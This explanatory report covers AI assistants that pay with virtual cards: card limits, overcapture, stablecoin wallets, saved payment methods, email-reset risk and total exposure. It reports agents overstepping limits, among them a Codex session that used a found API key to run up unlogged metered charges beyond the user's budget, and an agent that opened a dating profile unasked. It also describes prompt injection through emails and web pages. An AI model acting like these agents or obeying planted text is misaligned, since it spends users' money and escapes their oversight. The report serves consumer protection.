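# Personal AI assistants with a spending limit: how they pay, what protects the user, and how far they can be trusted

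## What a personal assistant with a payment card does

A personal AI assistant is a software system that runs errands for one user. It reads and answers email, keeps a calendar, operates a web browser and, if the user allows it, pays for things. The AI model at its centre is called the agent when it plans and takes actions. "Assistant" refers to the whole system, including the accounts and software around the model.

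A user can give a personal AI assistant a virtual card, a card number that exists only in software and can have its own spending limit, permitted merchant and expiry date. The limit caps spending on that card only. It does not prevent the assistant from spending by other means, buying the wrong thing or being manipulated by a stranger, and it does not determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

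These assistants are now consumer products. Google includes one, called Tasks, in the free version of its Gemini app. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported on 3 December that Google had extended Tasks from six countries to 184 more markets.

### From shopping agents to personal assistants

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, as a research preview in January 2025 and folded it into a broader "ChatGPT agent" that July. *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, published by AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a reporter's test of Operator. The reporter gave it a grocery list, a laptop specification and the requirements for a family holiday. The holiday had to have direct flights, no budget airlines and dates outside the children's university terms, which Operator had to look up. Operator was ready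 to buy after several minutes on each job, but the reporter stopped there, so the test did not cover payment.

On 30 April 2025 Visa announced that it would connect its network to AI systems from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and Mistral, with pilots starting that day and wider use planned for 2026. In *Visa wants to give AI your credit card to buy groceries* (O'Brien, 2025), Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said that agents were becoming good at finding goods but left the user to pay: "OK, you go buy it." Google followed in September 2025 with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses digitally signed records called mandates to authorise agents' purchases.

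OpenClaw, the assistant that spread in early 2026, came from a single Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, who published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. The program is free and open source, and it runs on the user's own computer. It relies on an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's, and users send it commands through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal. They can extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions, many of them from strangers.

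By early February OpenClaw had more than 160,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by 2 March it had 247,000. Owners soon wanted it to buy things. On 5 February Privacy, a company that sells virtual cards, published *How to Safely Give OpenClaw (or Any AI Agent) Spending Power* (2026), which advised owners to keep their real card away from the agent and give it a virtual one with a limit. Privacy had a commercial interest in this advice, but it could also cite Steinberger's own view that the program was "not meant for non-technical users" and three high-impact security advisories in three days. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, is easier to install, but the user still has to switch on the sandbox, a walled-off space for running untrusted code.

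Large companies released products through the rest of the year. Google launched Gemini Spark in May and renamed it Tasks in October, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026). On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, which *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) described as always-on agents with their own cloud computers. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented them as rivals to Meta's assistant from the same month. On 17 November *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks would be free in the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India. The Gemini app, which includes Tasks, has more than a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

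### The parts of the system

An AI model on its own takes in text and images and produces text. An assistant does everything else through connections that somebody has set up. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Gemini Spark can search, summarise, draft, reply to and forward emails, answer calendar invitations, and create, move or cancel events.

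The browser matters more for money. Gemini can work in the user's own copy of Chrome, where it can reach every site the user is signed in to, some of which may hold a saved card. It can also use a remote browser on Google's machines. The remote browser keeps working after the user shuts the laptop, but when a site asks for a sign-in, it stops and the user has to take over. It then keeps the sign-in data for later sessions until the user or Google deletes it.

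The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number, expiry date and security code, which it types into a checkout page as a person would. Privacy proposes this for OpenClaw, and it works at most shops. Gemini instead uses a wallet, Google Pay, under AP2, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). On supported cards, a digital token replaces the card number. The user can set a hard spending cap beforehand.

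The software around the model can also start a task without a new request. A Google user can set a task to start at a certain time of day or when something happens, such as a flight delay, so the assistant may be shopping while the user is asleep. Up to 15 tasks can run at once.

### Three errands on a 200-dollar card

A user might give an assistant a virtual card with a monthly limit of $200 and ask it to renew a web domain (the address of the user's website), buy a birthday present for a sister and book a train to visit her. If the renewal costs $20, the present about $50 and the train $90, the assistant spends about $160, leaving about $40 on the card for the month.

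Buying the present takes the most judgement. The table shows the steps of that purchase, from request to receipt. "Outside text" means words written by someone other than the user.

| Step | Outside text the agent reads | Choice the agent makes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a present | None, unless the user forwards someone else's email | How to read "about 50 dollars" | None |
| The agent looks up the date, the address and the sister's tastes | Emails and invitations from other people | Which details to rely on | None |
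| The agent searches shops | Listings, reviews, advertisements | Which shops to visit, which item to pick | None |
| The agent fills a basket | Delivery options, offers, terms | Quantity, delivery speed, extras | None |
| The user approves or refuses | None | None | None |
| The agent submits the payment | The payment page and any error message | Whether to try again after an error | The card issuer authorises the charge |
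| The shop confirms the order | Confirmation page and email | Where to file the receipt, whether to chase a problem | The shop collects the money, now or later |

Authorisation is the card issuer's response to the shop's request to charge the card at the moment of purchase. Capture is the later step in which the shop collects the money. Authorisation commits the user's money near the end of the process. By then, outside text, which enters at five of the seven steps, has already shaped most of the agent's choices. An approval request therefore shows the user the result of the agent's search but little of the search itself. For example, the user can refuse an ugly vase at 50 dollars, but cannot easily tell that the agent passed over a better one because of a planted review.

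Woodward's own example was similar. Gemini compared USB-C chargers for him and, before buying, asked what wattage and colour he wanted. It then found a code for 10 dollars off and checked out through Google Pay. The receipt goes to Google Wallet, where Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) found a new page that lists Gemini's purchases (*Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*). The example is a single successful purchase described by the executive in charge of the product, so it doesn't show how often such purchases go wrong. Woodward conceded that testing had not removed every mistake, and Rijo noted that the agent sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

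The other two errands carry different risks. Renewing a domain involves almost no choice, since there is one seller and a known price. But the job often begins with an email, and anyone can fake a renewal notice. Booking the train depends on the user's calendar, and if the agent picks the wrong day, the user may be left with a 90-dollar ticket they can't use.

### Four ways to lose money

A bad charge looks much the same on a card statement whatever caused it. The causes still need to be distinguished, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

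The agent may try to do what the user asked and get it wrong, for example by booking the train for the wrong day, or by buying a present twice because the payment page froze and the agent tried again. Privacy quotes an OpenClaw user whose agent misread a reply and started an argument with the insurer Lemonade. That story involved no payment, but the same mistake at a checkout would cost money.

The agent may also exceed its instructions. It may buy a train ticket when the user only asked the price, or add gift wrapping and express delivery when asked to buy a present. The best-known early case is Operator's purchase of a dozen eggs for $31, which AARP recalls. In February 2026, a computer science student found that his OpenClaw agent had opened a dating site profile for him and was screening matches without his explicit direction. Whether the agent has exceeded its instructions or made an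 honest error depends on how clear the instructions were. If the user said "about $50", a $58 present is fine and an $85 one is debatable. If the user said "no more than $50", both break the instruction.

An outsider may deceive the agent. Some deceptions would also work on a person, such as a shop that takes orders and ships nothing, or the forged renewal notice. Others exploit the way an AI model reads. The main one is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material the agent reads so that the agent does what the outsider wants. The text can be in a web page, an email or a document, and the agent may be able to read it even when the user can't see it. Google's examples for users mostly concern data, such as an instruction to forward private emails or post their contents publicly, but an outsider can also instruct an agent with a card to buy something.

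Last, somebody may steal the payment details and use them without the agent. The thief might get them from a shop's records, a chat log or the computer the assistant runs on. Google tells users to enter payment details on the web page itself, never in the task conversation. OpenClaw 2.0 stores passwords and access keys unencrypted on disk, so anyone who can read the disk can read them.

More careful instructions reduce errors, and a request for approval can catch an agent that does more than the user asked, but neither helps once a thief has the card number. The 200-dollar limit applies to all four kinds of loss, but only for money spent with that card.

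### How much the agent decides alone

An assistant can have one of three levels of autonomy over a purchase. At the lowest level, the assistant recommends options and the user buys. For example, it finds three trains and the user books one. At the middle level, the assistant prepares the purchase and pays only if the user approves it. At the highest level, the assistant pays within a budget without asking, and the user learns of the purchase from the receipt.

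In April 2025 Forestell expected buyers to move up these levels over time. At first, an agent would check with the buyer about a particular plane ticket. Later, O'Brien reported, it could spend up to $1,500 on any airline for a given trip. Google and OpenAI have so far required approval for ordinary purchases. Gemini is designed to pause before it clicks "Buy", even if the user has set a spending cap. OpenAI said at the launch of ChatGPT agent that it would ask permission before a purchase and refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. An OpenClaw owner can go straight to the highest level by putting a card number into the program's configuration.

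The level can differ between errands. The domain renewal has a fixed price and a known seller, so it is a fair candidate for payment without approval, provided the agent goes to the registrar's own site and ignores links in emails. No single present is the right one, so the user will probably want to see the agent's choice before it pays. For the train, a user whose plans may change might ask only for a recommendation.

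Google warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Requiring the user's approval protects against this only if the agent waits for an answer, and a fare may rise while it waits. Without approval, the card limit is often the last check before the money is committed. The card issuer applies that limit and can see the merchant and the amount, but it has no record of what the user asked for.

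## How a card's spending limit works and when it can be exceeded

The issuer checks a card's spending limit at authorisation but not at capture, when the shop collects the money. This explains most of the ways spending can exceed a limit.

### From the shop's request to the refund

Suppose the agent finds a $50 birthday present and enters the card details on the shop's payment page. The shop's payment company sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer. Stripe, a payments company, runs a service called Issuing that lets other businesses create cards. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks that the balance behind the card is large enough, that the card is active and that its spending controls allow the purchase. The business that created the card can add its own check, but its server must answer within two seconds.

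If the purchase passes, Stripe approves it and places a hold on the $50, deducting the sum from the available balance and keeping it in reserve. The shop has not yet received the money. It usually captures, or claims, the payment within 24 hours, although hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. If the shop cancels the sale, it releases the hold. If it does neither, the hold eventually expires, typically after seven days for an online card payment, according to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*. The shop can still capture the payment after the hold expires.

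When a merchant captures a payment, Stripe does not check the card's spending controls or whether the card is active or paused, and it says that "captures for approved authorisations always succeed". A refund is a separate transaction, and Stripe calls linking refunds to purchases "an inexact science". An assistant that does the user's bookkeeping could therefore match a refund to the wrong purchase.

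Holds can also use up a limit too early, because Stripe counts open authorisations as well as captures towards the total. Suppose the payment page freezes while the agent is buying the present, and the agent tries again. The shop now has two authorisations for $50 but completes only one order. With $20 for the domain renewal and $90 for the train, the total comes to $210, so the issuer declines the train ticket even though the three errands cost only $160. *Estimated and Incremental Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Visa Merchants* (Visa, 2024) gives a merchant 24 hours to reverse an authorisation once it knows that the sale will not go ahead, and the train fare may rise in that time.

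### The controls on a card

A limit can apply to each purchase, to a period such as a day or a month, or to the whole life of the card. When two limits overlap, Stripe applies the stricter one (*Issuing spending controls*). If a business sets no limit on a new card, Stripe sets a default of $500 a day, which would allow $15,000 over a 30-day month.

Stripe starts every date-based period at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. If a monthly limit follows the calendar month, an agent with a $200 limit could spend $200 just before the reset and another $200 just after it, on the same evening. A lifetime limit never resets. Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards*, a guide from another card provider, recommends lifetime limits for single-use cards because a daily or monthly limit would reset, allowing new charges if someone later unlocked the card.

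Other controls restrict where the card works. Card networks sort merchants into categories, such as airlines or restaurants, and an issuer can allow or block purchases by category or by the merchant's country. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a travel agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels. A spending limit on one category does not block the others, so a card whose only rule is a $40 weekly limit on fast food would still work at a jeweller's.

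A merchant lock is narrower because it ties the card to one seller. Stripe offers this control only in a private preview, but the virtual-card company Privacy promotes it for agents in *Secure payments for you and your AI Agents*. A thief who wants to shop elsewhere has little use for a locked card. The lock works well for the domain renewal, where the user already knows the seller, but poorly for the birthday present, because the agent has to search many shops first. If the card is locked to a marketplace with thousands of sellers, the agent may still be able to buy almost anything.

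A single-use card closes after one payment. Stripe can also cancel a card after a larger number of payments. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* says that an approved authorisation above $1 counts as a payment immediately, but a smaller one counts only if the merchant captures it, because many merchants send a request for $1 or less just to test a card. Payments on a single-use card can fail if a purchase is split into several charges, or if a test charge leaves too little on the card for the purchase. Spendesk's *Lifespan and FAQ of our single-use cards* advises customers whose payment failed because of a test charge to request a slightly higher budget.

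Protection against overspending also depends on where the card's money comes from. The user loads a prepaid card with a fixed sum, and the issuer declines any purchase that exceeds the remaining balance. This check applies in addition to the spending limit. A debit card draws on a bank account, whose balance may be far larger than the assistant's budget and so offer little protection. With a credit card, the issuer lends the money, so any spending over the budget becomes debt.

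Pausing a card stops new authorisations, but a merchant can still collect a payment that the issuer authorised earlier. A user who notices a strange hotel booking and pauses the card may still be charged weeks later.

### Who can change the limit

These settings protect the user only if the agent can't change them. Mercury, which provides banking services to businesses, launched cards for agents in August 2026. Mercury's *Agent cards* says the agent can fetch the card number, expiry date and security code, but only a person can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and these rules "can't be turned off". The user can set a daily, weekly or monthly limit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) also lists permitted merchants and spending categories among the controls, but Mercury's guide describes only limits on the amount and says finer controls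 will come later. The expense-management company Ramp is building similar cards with Visa.

Stripe leaves more to the developer. An agent with the right access to a Stripe account can create cards itself, and Stripe also suggests using software that monitors spending and adjusts the limit as spending nears the threshold. Privacy advertises a connection that gives an assistant "strategic card management and total control through conversation". This is convenient for tidying up old cards, but users need to know exactly which settings the assistant can change. A limit gives no protection if an outsider can trick the agent into raising it.

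### How a $200 limit can lead to a $276 bill

Suppose a Visa card has a monthly limit of $200, and the agent spends $120 at one shop and, a few seconds later, $120 at another. Stripe adds up spending "on a best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so the running total may still be zero when the second request arrives. In that case, Stripe compares only the second $120 with the $200 limit and approves the purchase, which brings the user's committed spending to $240.

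Visa also lets most online merchants charge up to 15% more than the issuer authorised. If both shops charge the full 15% extra, the bill is 2 × $120 × 1.15 = $276.

That figure could be higher, because more purchases of up to $200 each could pass in the same half-minute. A person rarely buys from several shops within 30 seconds, but an assistant that runs many tasks at once might. The 30-second delay is Stripe's own figure, and other issuers may total spending faster or slower.

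Payments companies call the excess at capture an overcapture. It exists because some merchants don't know the final price when they ask for approval. Unlike a request for extra funds, it creates no new authorisation, so the issuer has nothing to decline. The permitted excess depends on the network and the type of business, according to Stripe's *Capture more than the authorized amount on a payment*:

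- On Visa, it is 20% for restaurants, taxis and beauty salons, and 15% for hotels and for most other purchases that the cardholder makes online. Car rental companies may add 15% or $75, whichever is greater, so a $100 rental could become $175.
- On American Express, it is 15% for shops, grocers, hotels and car rental, 20% for taxis and salons, and generally 30% for restaurants.
- On Mastercard, only restaurants in the United States qualify, at 30%.

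The example therefore fits Visa and, at ordinary shops, American Express, but not Mastercard, where the two purchases would normally stay at $240. *Mastercard Transaction Processing Excellence Program*, a summary of Mastercard's fees by the payments company Evolved, lists a charge for merchants whose captured amount differs from a final authorisation. Visa's allowance also excludes merchants in the European Economic Area.

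Card issuers cannot always refuse a final charge that is higher than the amount they authorised. Airwallex issues cards to businesses, and its *Handle Overcaptures* explains that it must honour these excess charges within Visa-style thresholds, and that they can exceed the card's limit and push the wallet below zero. A prepaid balance therefore stops a second $120 purchase, but a shop may still be able to add $18 to the first.

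Tips, fees and exchange rates can also take spending over the limit. Stripe warns that this can happen because tips and fees may post after the purchase. Visa tells merchants not to include a tip in their estimate, so any tip must be added later. For a purchase in a foreign currency, the amount in the card's own currency is not final until capture.

A hotel that needs more money can also send an incremental authorisation, which is a request to raise the approved amount. Visa sets no cap on the number or size of these requests, but each one goes back to the issuer, which can refuse it.

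The hardest case is a capture without approval, known as a force post or forced capture. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*, a help page for cards that run on Stripe, gives a legitimate example: payment terminals on aircraft usually have no internet connection, so the airline sends the charges after landing. Other merchants, by mistake or dishonestly, capture money after the issuer has declined the purchase. Stripe pays these charges too, and Procurify tells customers they can't block forced captures because some are legitimate.

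A merchant can charge even a cancelled single-use card without authorisation. In one scenario Stripe describes, the issuer approves a $15 purchase and Stripe cancels the card, but the merchant then captures a further $5 that the issuer never approved. Network rules require Stripe to process the charge, and the cardholder may have to dispute it. Visa charges a fee for captures that match no authorisation, which discourages the practice but doesn't prevent it.

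The promises that card companies make to owners of agents are too strong. Privacy advertises controls that ensure an agent "never spends a dollar more than you intended", and Mercury writes that an agent "can never spend above these limits". Mercury's promise is safer on excess captures because its agent cards run on Mastercard. Neither promise mentions captures that arrive without approval. Stripe, Airwallex and Procurify describe what the rules permit but give no figures for how often it happens, so the $276 bill shows what is possible but not what a typical user should expect.

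### Settings that close the gaps

A user can close some of these gaps completely and can only narrow others.

| Gap | Useful setting | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Several purchases pass before the issuer updates the total | One single-use card per purchase, or a prepaid balance equal to the budget | The limits on separate cards add up |
| The merchant captures more than the issuer approved | A limit below the real budget: $173 for a $200 budget at 15% | The shop can still charge the excess |
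| Tips and later fees | Block restaurants, taxis, hotels and car rental if the assistant doesn't need them | Fees from permitted merchants |
| A periodic limit refills | A lifetime limit | The user must create a new card when the budget runs out |
| The merchant captures money without approval | None; few merchants should have the card number | The user must notice the charge and dispute it |
| The merchant captures an old authorisation after a pause | None; the user can ask the merchant to cancel | The approved charge may still arrive |

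A limit per purchase does not cap total spending. With a limit of $60, an agent stuck in a loop could make five purchases in 30 seconds and spend $300. The limit works better combined with a maximum number of payments. If a card allows *n* payments of at most *p* dollars each, and merchants can add up to a fraction *e* at capture, the approved purchases cost at most *n* × *p* × (1 + *e*) dollars.

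For the three errands, the user could create three single-use cards with lifetime limits of $22 for the domain, $55 for the present and $95 for the train, which leave a little room for test charges and small price differences. The limits add up to $172. If each card went 15% over its limit, the total would be $197.80, which is within the $200 budget even if the agent makes all three purchases in the same second. Captures without approval could still exceed the budget, and so could charges from a merchant in a category with a larger allowance.

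A developer who builds an assistant on Stripe can also keep a running total on their own server, which can refuse a purchase during the two seconds before approval without waiting for Stripe's total to catch up. The server has to record the first $120 as soon as it approves it. Stripe lets the developer choose whether to approve or decline a purchase when the server doesn't answer in time, and the developer should choose to decline.

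Software can also compare each captured amount with the authorised one. Stripe, for example, shows how an agent can dispute the extra $17 when a $75 purchase settles at $92. This happens after payment, so it reduces losses but doesn't enforce the limit.

### Subscriptions, free trials and replaced cards

A subscription can charge a card months or years after the user agreed to it. The registrar that renews the domain for $20 today may keep the card details and charge the card again next year. A merchant-locked card with a $22 limit per purchase allows another $20 charge, but the issuer will decline one for $35. The refusal doesn't cancel the contract, though, and the registrar may still ask for the money or let the domain lapse.

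A spending limit is hard to apply to a free trial because there is no charge to check at sign-up. The seller usually sends a request for zero dollars to confirm that the card is valid, and Stripe approves such requests by default if they pass basic security checks. The first real charge comes when the trial ends.

Single-use cards differ in how they treat free trials that begin with a zero-dollar check. According to Privacy's guide to *Single-Use Cards*, a card that has passed such a check closes after 24 hours. A seller therefore cannot charge it after a week-long trial. On a single-use card from Stripe, a zero-dollar check does not count as the one permitted payment, so the first month's fee can go through if it is within the limit, and only the second month's fails. A user who lets an assistant sign up for trials needs to know which kind of card it is using.

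The notice of the first charge may also go to an inbox that the assistant reads. *Visa Core Rules and Visa Product and Service Rules* (Visa, 2024) allows a dispute if the seller didn't clearly tell the cardholder about later charges. The seller can defend itself by proving that the cardholder expressly agreed to those charges and that it gave at least seven days' notice. If the assistant ticked the box agreeing to the charges and filed the notice, the user may never have seen either.

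Stripe allows recurring charges on an expired card until someone cancels the card. Replacing the card may not stop these charges either, because card networks run services that send the new card's details to merchants that have the old ones on file. Stripe counts spending on the old card towards the new card's limit, so an agent can't get another $200 by reporting its card lost. Refunds to a cancelled card can still reach the user, often through a bank account or the replacement card.

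### Prefunded stablecoin wallets

A stablecoin wallet has a firmer spending limit than a card. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar each. The payment network rejects any transfer larger than the wallet's balance, so a wallet holding $200 can't be used to spend $276 unless someone adds money.

Agents can spend stablecoins through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes how it works. When an agent requests something from a server, such as a data file, the server replies with the web's standard "payment required" code, 402, along with a price and payment details. The agent signs a payment message and repeats its request. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the message and moves the coins, and the server then delivers the file. No person has to approve any of these steps. The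 paper cites an estimate that x402 handled payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026.

An agent cannot spend more than the wallet's balance, but it may spend all of it quickly. A dishonest server can quote an inflated price or lead the agent into a loop of small payments. A thief who intercepts a signed payment message may be able to submit it again and debit the wallet twice. Stantchev's remedy is software that checks each payment before the agent signs it. The software limits spending per payment, in any 24 hours and per server, and rejects duplicates.

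These caps resemble the controls on a card, but they run in the agent's own software. Stantchev's threat model does not cover insiders who misuse the wallet's signing key, and anyone with that key could pay without passing the checks. The experiments measure how well the software removes personal data from payment messages, using 2,000 artificial examples, so they do not show how well the caps limit spending.

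Stablecoin payments have no chargeback, the procedure by which a bank reverses a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, so the user gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it. A user can permanently lose all $200 in a wallet, while a user with a $200 card limit may face a bill for $276 and recover some or all of it. A wallet holding $5 makes sense for buying data files at a few cents each. For a train ticket, most users are better off with a card, which can go over its limit but lets them dispute the charge.

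### Staying within the limit and still buying the wrong thing

The issuer has no record of what the user asked for, so a purchase can pass every check on the card and still be the wrong one. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, the purchase is within the card's limit even though the company didn't approve it.

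The same could happen with the domain. The user asks for a renewal at $20, and the agent moves the domain to another registrar for $12. This saves $8, but the user may lose the email service that came with the old contract. A merchant lock would have prevented this, because the change of seller appears in the card data.

The check on a card payment usually doesn't detect a change in the goods. Stripe's example of an authorisation request gives the merchant's name, category, city and country, along with the purchase amount. A developer can attach an order number and a permitted seller to the card, and the developer's server can compare these with the request before approving it, but the request still doesn't list what is in the basket. Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, asks the agent for a reason as well as an amount in a "spend request", but the agent writes that reason itself.

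The issuer approves the charge even if the agent books the train to the sister's city for the wrong Saturday, because the railway is a permitted merchant, the category is correct and the fare is the $90 the user expected.

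## How the assistant can spend money without the card

A virtual card's limit applies only to that card number. An assistant that works in the user's own browser may also be able to pay with cards saved in shop accounts, a digital wallet, pay-later credit or a bank account, and the virtual card's issuer doesn't see those payments. The user's exposure, the most they could lose in a given period across all the ways the assistant can pay, can therefore be many times the card's limit.

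### Payment methods already in the browser

When a user signs in to a website, the browser stores a small file called a cookie that keeps them signed in. An agent working in that browser is then signed in too. With permission, Gemini can also use saved passwords to sign in to more sites, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes how Claude clicks, types and fills in forms "using your existing logins".

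At a shop with a saved card, the agent can order without entering card details, and the shop charges the card on file. If the agent buys the sister's present at a marketplace where the user once saved a debit card, and the checkout page selects that card by default, the $50 comes out of the bank account and the virtual card still has its full $200. Store credit and gift balances involve no card issuer. A digital wallet such as Google Pay may hold the user's ordinary credit card alongside the virtual one, so the agent has to pick the right one.

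Pay-later lenders pay the shop and collect from the customer in instalments, so the assistant can spend money the user doesn't have yet. In the United States, Chrome's autofill offers this on desktop computers at selected shops for purchases over $35, according to Google. The shopper clicks on the card fields and chooses Affirm, and Chrome fills in a separate virtual card number from Affirm, according to Affirm's *Google Pay*. The purchase doesn't use the assistant's own card, so that card's limit doesn't apply. In March 2025, Google's *Buy Now, Pay Later* listed the permitted basket as $50 to $30,000 for Affirm and $35 to $1,200 for Zip, another lender, though each lender decides whom it accepts. Nawrocki (2026), in *Stripe Brings Agentic AI to BNPL Loans*, reported that Affirm and Klarna were also working with Stripe to let agents start pay-later purchases directly. Lenders generally don't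 report these loans to credit bureaus, according to the Richmond Fed's *Buy Now, Pay Later*, so the user may be slow to notice the debt.

An open bank session is the most direct route, since the assistant can transfer money without going through a shop. Some banks try to block agents, and Claude asks for permission before it opens a financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Such checks make an unwanted payment less likely, but they don't reduce the amount the assistant could spend. Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among Gemini's possible mistakes, and it holds the user responsible for them.

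The agent may even control the card limit. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists the functions of Privacy's connector for Claude, which include creating a card, reading its number, unpausing it and changing its spending limit. An agent with all four functions could raise a $200 limit or issue itself a second card, up to whatever ceiling Privacy sets for the account.

### Why access to email matters most

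Websites usually send password reset links by email, so anyone who can read a user's inbox can request a link and use it. Li, Wang and Sun's *Email as a Master Key* called this a single point of failure in 2018. Of the 239 busy websites it examined, 89% would reset a password by email alone.

For *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter tested 50 major shopping, social media, entertainment, finance, travel and email sites between August and October 2024. They recorded what each site required for signing in and for resetting a password, then combined the two sets of rules to work out what it takes to get into an account. For example, a site may require a password and a texted code to sign in, but also let anyone with a texted code reset the password, so someone who can read the user's texts can get in without knowing the password.

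Someone with access only to a user's email account could open 44 (89.8%) of the 49 sites that let users sign in with a single factor, such as a password. Two-factor login asks for a second proof, such as a code from an app. With it switched on, email alone opened 6 of the 33 sites that offered it (18.2%). The protection weakens if the assistant can also read text messages, for instance because the user's phone copies them to the computer. Judging by the sign-in rules that Wang and colleagues recorded, email and text messages together would open 25 of those 33 sites.

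The sample is small and two years old, and not every account on these sites can spend money. The researchers also left out the extra checks some sites run when a login looks unusual. Those checks would hinder a stranger on an unknown computer more than an agent in the user's own browser, so the figures may be more accurate for assistants than for ordinary intruders.

Security standards only partly address the problem. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards institute NIST, forbids sites from using email as a separate channel for authentication but exempts emailed recovery codes. A site can therefore comply and still send a recovery code to an inbox the assistant reads.

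An outsider who can get the agent to act on the user's email doesn't need the email password. *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) quotes an example by the programmer Simon Willison in which a stranger writes to the assistant, asking it to forward password-reset emails and then delete them. SecurityWeek reported that in the PleaseFix demonstrations, Zenity's researchers got an agent to pass on codes from Gmail and took over Slack and X accounts. In February 2026, Fowler had heard of no major breach caused by email agents, but thought this might only mean that attackers had not yet tried.

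The inbox also holds the order confirmations and sign-in alerts that are often the first sign of trouble, and whoever directs the assistant can have them removed. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* describes a simulation in which an attacker inside a compromised account used its AI assistant to create an inbox rule that hid alerts about suspicious sign-ins. Even without an attacker, an assistant that files receipts may archive the confirmation of its own mistaken order before the user sees it.

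### Obligations that need no payment today

Some commitments require no payment when the agent makes them, so the card issuer has no charge to check. Suppose that while arranging the train journey, the agent reserves a $140 hotel room, payable on arrival, at a hotel that charges no-shows the full price. If the user never sees the booking, they may owe the hotel $140, even if the issuer declines the charge to the virtual card.

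Similarly, a one-year subscription contract at $20 a month commits the user to $240, but the card issuer sees only the first $20.

A card's spending limit does not cap what an assistant can agree to by email. If a plumber sends a quote for $900 and the assistant replies "Yes, please go ahead", the plumber may turn up and expect payment. Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for the messages Claude sends as well as the purchases it makes. Google says that Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a web form or schedules an event. A user who approves dozens of these requests a week will have to read each one closely to notice a message that commits them to a payment.

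### The assistant's own bill

Running the model also costs money. With a flat subscription, heavy users normally have to wait once they reach a limit. For example, Google allows 20 multi-step browser tasks a day on its AI Pro plan and 200 on AI Ultra. OpenClaw owners often pay the model's provider by the token, a unit of text, so their bill grows with use.

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a developer who posts as dev112 describes dividing a large image and video job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and telling each to keep working until its share was complete. When one session used up its subscription allowance, it wrote programs that called OpenAI's metered service, using an access key from a settings file in the folder where it worked. On 19 July, the programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. OpenAI charged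 the developer's card for three automatic top-ups, $329.25 in all, and the month's total was $812.47, although the developer had set a $600 limit.

The developer's instructions had ruled out the ChatGPT website but hadn't mentioned the metered service. The calls didn't appear in Codex's own log because separate programs had made them. The developer found the charges only on the billing page. The account comes from one user, but it draws on billing exports, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a script using such a key would produce metered charges. A personal assistant that can run programs and read files could run up charges in the same way.

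Small routine costs add up too. Notebookcheck described a setting that made OpenClaw check every 30 minutes whether any task was due. Each check sent 120,000 tokens to an expensive model and cost about $0.75, and one user paid for roughly 25 of them overnight. At that rate, the checks alone would cost $36 a day, or $1,080 over 30 days, even if the assistant never carried out a task.

Ferraro (2025), in *AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared*, written for Privacy, recommends paying the model provider with a separate card that is locked to that provider and has its own limit. This works best with prepaid credit, because a declined top-up then stops the model. If the provider bills afterwards, the user still owes for whatever the model has used.

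### Adding up the exposure

A user can estimate exposure by listing every route and adding the most that could leave through each one. Two routes into the same bank account must not count twice, so it helps to group them by source of money. If source *k* holds *F*ₖ dollars and each route *r* into it has a cap *L*ᵣ, then

exposure = Σₖ min(*F*ₖ, Σᵣ *L*ᵣ)

where the inner sum covers the routes into source *k*. If any route into a source has no cap, the whole of *F*ₖ counts. For credit, *F*ₖ is the amount the user could still borrow, and for an obligation it is the amount the user would owe.

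The table applies this to one month of the three errands. Zip's $1,200 is the published maximum for one basket. The other amounts are for an imaginary user with a prepaid virtual card and prepaid model credit.

| Source of money | Everyday profile and inbox | Separate profile and email address, no saved cards |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual card | $200 | $200 |
| Credit card saved in Chrome and Google Pay | $3,000 | $0 |
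| Bank account, through an open session and a debit card saved at the marketplace | $2,400 | $0 |
| Store credit at the marketplace | $60 | $0 |
| One pay-later purchase through Zip | $1,200 | $0 |
| One missed hotel booking | $140 | $140 |
| Model use, on its own card | $100 | $100 |
| **Exposure** | **$7,100** | **$440** |

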